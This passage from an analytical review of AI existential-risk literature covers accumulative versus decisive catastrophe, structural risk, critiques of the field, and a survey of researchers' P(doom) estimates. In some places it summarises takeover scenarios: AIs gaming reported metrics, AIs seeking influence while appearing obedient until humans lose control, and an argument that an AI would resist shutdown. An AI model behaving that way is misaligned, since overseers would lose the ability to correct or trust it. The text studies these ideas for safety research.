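They concluded that each disputed assumption was either unnecessary or still plausible enough to support the argument. This is a modest defence, since the most thorough assessment they knew of put the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, far below the 90% that Soares later gave. It also changes the argument, because two of the four replies depend on what companies would find profitable, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom had reasoned mainly from what any rational agent would do. The economic claim is easier to test, because researchers can study real companies, but it could also turn out to be false.

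### Sudden takeover or slow collapse

The reply that gradual progress could also end badly does not specify what such an ending would look like. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argued that the usual account considers only one kind. She called it the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord had limited his definition of existential catastrophe to single decisive events.

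Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed an alternative called the accumulative hypothesis, in which many AIs cause smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. This doesn't require a superintelligence. She used systems analysis to explain how the harms could add up.

1. An AI causes a local disturbance, such as a wave of false news or a fault in a trading program.
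2. The disturbance spreads through connected systems, as the failure of one power station can spread through a grid.
3. Disturbances strengthen one another. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance.
4. The system reaches a threshold where a small shock changes all of it.

The hypothesis depends on AI damaging institutions faster than people can repair them, and Kasirzadeh gave no measurement of either rate. Suppose society can survive any shock smaller than its resilience, which starts at 100 points. If disruptions remove five points a year and repairs restore three, resilience falls to 70 after 15 years, and a shock of 70 that society would once have survived now destroys it. Even without a shock, resilience would run out after 50 years. It would run out after 31 if damage also weakened the ability to make repairs,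 so that they restored only 3% of the remaining resilience each year. If repairs keep up with the damage, resilience does not fall.

She illustrated the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, propaganda tailored to each reader has made public debate nearly impossible, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. People who no longer trust the news cannot agree on what to do, governments fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

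The hardest step to accept in Kasirzadeh's scenario is the last one, from collapse to permanent collapse. She considered the objection that earlier civilisations fell without ending humanity. She replied that the modern world is far more connected, and cited COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but the world recovered from it. Connections also let undamaged regions help damaged ones. Her scenario is more convincing as a global catastrophe than as an existential one, and she allowed for this weaker reading.

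The distinction is still useful for policy. Kasirzadeh recommended central control of advanced AI, similar to the control of nuclear weapons, to prevent a decisive catastrophe. For an accumulative one, she wanted separate bodies to monitor different parts of society and share what they found, as financial regulators do. Barrett and Baum's review boards could stop a dangerous project, but they would have no reason to stop the ordinary products in the 2040 scenario.

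Her criticism of the early literature is only partly fair. She acknowledged that not everyone had accepted the decisive hypothesis, but the exceptions she named were recent. She cited five works by Bostrom and none by Sotala, Turchin, Yampolskiy or Baum. Sotala's branches included a gradual shift of power to AIs, and his point that one catastrophe could lead to a worse one is close to her mechanism. Turchin and Denkenberger had included an economy in which people slowly become unnecessary. Even Bostrom's 2002 classification had a group for gradual outcomes, which he called whimpers. Two of the 16 articles in the systematic review are also exceptions. One modelled the gradual spread of advanced AI through society, and the other examined how economic policy might shape a superintelligence.

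Most of these gradual stories still end with very capable AIs in charge, as do two that Burden and colleagues took from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In one, AIs that run police forces and companies pursue targets such as a fall in reported crime, and people slowly lose control of institutions whose reported results look good. In the other, AIs seek influence while appearing obedient, until a war or natural disaster sets off a chain of failures and people can't regain control. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, by contrast, no person or AI has to take over. The early authors had listed slow routes to catastrophe, but ASI-PATH, the formal model that received the most work, left them out.

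### Dangers without a culprit

In 2019 the AI policy researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe criticised the habit of sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse, because both categories direct attention to the person or machine that made the last mistake. They argued that AI can also create structural risks by changing people's circumstances so that reasonable choices become dangerous.

Nuclear instability, one of the newer concerns in Burden and colleagues' history, shows the difference. Suppose AI helps one country track another's missile submarines. The second country can no longer be sure its missiles would survive an attack, so it has more reason to launch them at the first warning. Nuclear war has become more likely, even though the AI works as intended and nobody has misused it.

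This case fits poorly in Yampolskiy's grid, which classifies AIs by how they became dangerous, because the AI here did not become dangerous. ASI-PATH excludes the case because it involves no superintelligence. Turchin and Denkenberger came closer to covering it with their column for several agents, which included arms races.

Other early work treated competition as something policy could change. McLean and colleagues' review includes a 2020 model by Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri, who described the race to build AGI as an all-pay contest, in which every competitor bears the cost of competing but only the winner gets the prize. They suggested adding a second prize, among other measures. Suppose the first prize is worth $100 billion and skipping safety tests raises a company's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. Skipping them is then worth $10 billion. With a second prize of $40 billion, winning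 is worth only $60 billion more than losing, so skipping the tests is worth $6 billion. A company that expects an accident to cost it $8 billion would therefore run the tests only if there were a second prize.

The early authors did consider social structure, but mostly as a reason why somebody might build or release an unsafe AI. They said much less about safe AIs that make the world more dangerous.

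### A small community and its values

In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticized the study of existential risk more broadly. They argued that a small, unrepresentative group had built the field on contested values, including great concern for the distant future and hope that technology would transform humanity. They wanted the field to use more of the methods of ordinary risk research and to give more people a say in which risks are acceptable.

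Kasirzadeh similarly observed in a footnote that prominent writers on superintelligence often support effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, or longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. Some people who study AI's social harms find these views objectionable or irrelevant, which may help explain why the two groups rarely connect their work.

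Values can change which risk looks most urgent, even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose one danger has a 0.05% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, and another has a 50% chance of killing ten million. The expected number of deaths is four million for the first and five million for the second. If extinction would also prevent 100 billion future lives, and those lives count equally, the expected loss from the first danger rises to 54 million lives. Someone who gives no weight to people who might never exist would deal with the second danger first.

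The criticism is weaker against the claims about how AI behaves. Omohundro argued that a chess robot would resist being switched off because its goal is to win games, and the soundness of that argument doesn't depend on his views about future generations. A disaster that kills ten million people is also terrible by almost any moral standard. The community's narrowness matters more for the probability estimates, because most of them came from its members' judgement.

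Burden and colleagues reported that political and social scientists have since joined the field. However, they also cited a survey in which leading researchers on AI safety and governance disagreed considerably about which catastrophic scenarios were most likely, and most were very unsure of their own estimates.

### Sorting the sceptics

People who doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk are a varied group too. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) distinguished denialists, who dismiss the danger, from sceptics, who accept that there is some risk but doubt its extent. They also sorted the objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved".

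| Category | Typical objection | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Illusions about time | Superintelligence is centuries away | Safety may take even longer to work out |
| Uncertainty as reassurance | Nobody understands intelligence well enough to study its dangers | Ignorance is no reason to stop preparing |
| Other priorities | Present problems matter more | Work on safety can help with both |
| Impossibility | Machines will never do this | People once thought much of today's AI impossible |

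The reply about time is sound. If superintelligence is 50 years away and reliable safety measures would take 60 years to develop, work on them should have started ten years ago. An objector would need to show both that superintelligence is far off and that safety measures will take less time to develop than it will.

Some of Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's other replies do not address the objections. They answered the objection that a catastrophe requires a long chain of events by saying that AI is already harmful and becomes more dangerous as it grows more complex. That may be true, but it does not show that the chain is likely to be completed. Sotala's disjunctive argument was a much better answer. The computer scientist Michael Littman compared designing safeguards for AGI to designing airbags before anybody has thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy replied that researchers had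 already published a good deal on AI safety, but this does not show that the researchers' safeguards would work.

Sorting objections by the mistake involved also assumes that each one is a mistake. Yampolskiy was a party to the dispute, and the scheme has no category for objections that are partly right, such as Benthall's point about data and hardware. Some of the people it covers are hardly opponents of safety research. For example, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answered Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who had put the chance of a good outcome without special intervention at 90%. That still leaves a 10% chance of a bad outcome, which would be alarming in most other fields.

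### What other AI researchers know

Individual estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, informally called "P(doom)", range from less than 1% by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, to 99% by Yampolskiy. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out why they differ. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. Two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

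Field found that beliefs about AI tended to fall into two groups. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others exaggerated the catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AIs to develop drives for control and self-preservation. The views overlapped, however. Although 43% agreed that the risks were overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

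Respondents also rated their knowledge of four ideas from AI safety.

| Idea | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem: making AIs reliably pursue human values | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition: giving an AI the goals people would choose if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

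The last two come directly from the early literature. Instrumental convergence is a central premise of the main argument for danger, so most of these respondents accepted or rejected the conclusion without knowing much about that premise, at least by name. Yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. Either people had learned the idea without its name, or they had thought of it independently.

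Field suggested that unfamiliarity might explain more of the scepticism than real disagreement. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The direction of causation is also unclear, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers.

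Safety researchers may account for much of the link, because they knew the terms and were far more worried than the other respondents. But there were very few of them. Their average ratings of the statements are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven safety researchers gave ratings. Most came from a fellowship that also funded the survey.

Field's experiment is also evidence against the explanation that sceptics had simply never heard the arguments. Each participant read one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions barely changed, and Field could not show that any of the texts had an effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but if the arguments had been new to sceptics, reading one might have changed their opinions more.

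One respondent thought the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI and not from slow, accumulating harms to society. This is also Kasirzadeh's position, and it fits neither of Field's two groups, since a person can believe that AI is a controllable tool and still expect it to cause a catastrophe.

### Cited, reused or shown to be correct

Researchers often reuse classifications that others have cited. The AI Risk Repository adopted Yampolskiy's grid partly because it was so widely cited. Field similarly took the survey's safety terms from literature reviews, including Everitt, Lea and Hutter's *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), and its groups of objections from Yampolskiy's earlier work on sceptics. A familiar scheme saves time and makes results easier to compare, which are good reasons to use it even if nobody has checked it.

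An idea that appears repeatedly in this literature may be popular without having independent support. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), the database includes the six risk categories from McLean and colleagues' review. They had drawn those categories from the 16 articles they reviewed, so one author's idea can enter the database through the original paper and again through the review.

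Showing that an early claim was correct takes a different kind of work. Researchers could test a classification by checking whether people working independently put the same case in the same category, and whether the category leads them to a safeguard that works. They could test a claim about behaviour, such as Omohundro's drives, by observing AIs under conditions that rule out simpler explanations, which the first experiments on shutdown struggled to do. To test a probability, they would need a record of outcomes for at least some of the steps that lead to a catastrophe. Experts at the 2026 workshop still considered most modelling of AI risk qualitative, so many of its claims are not yet precise enough to test this way.
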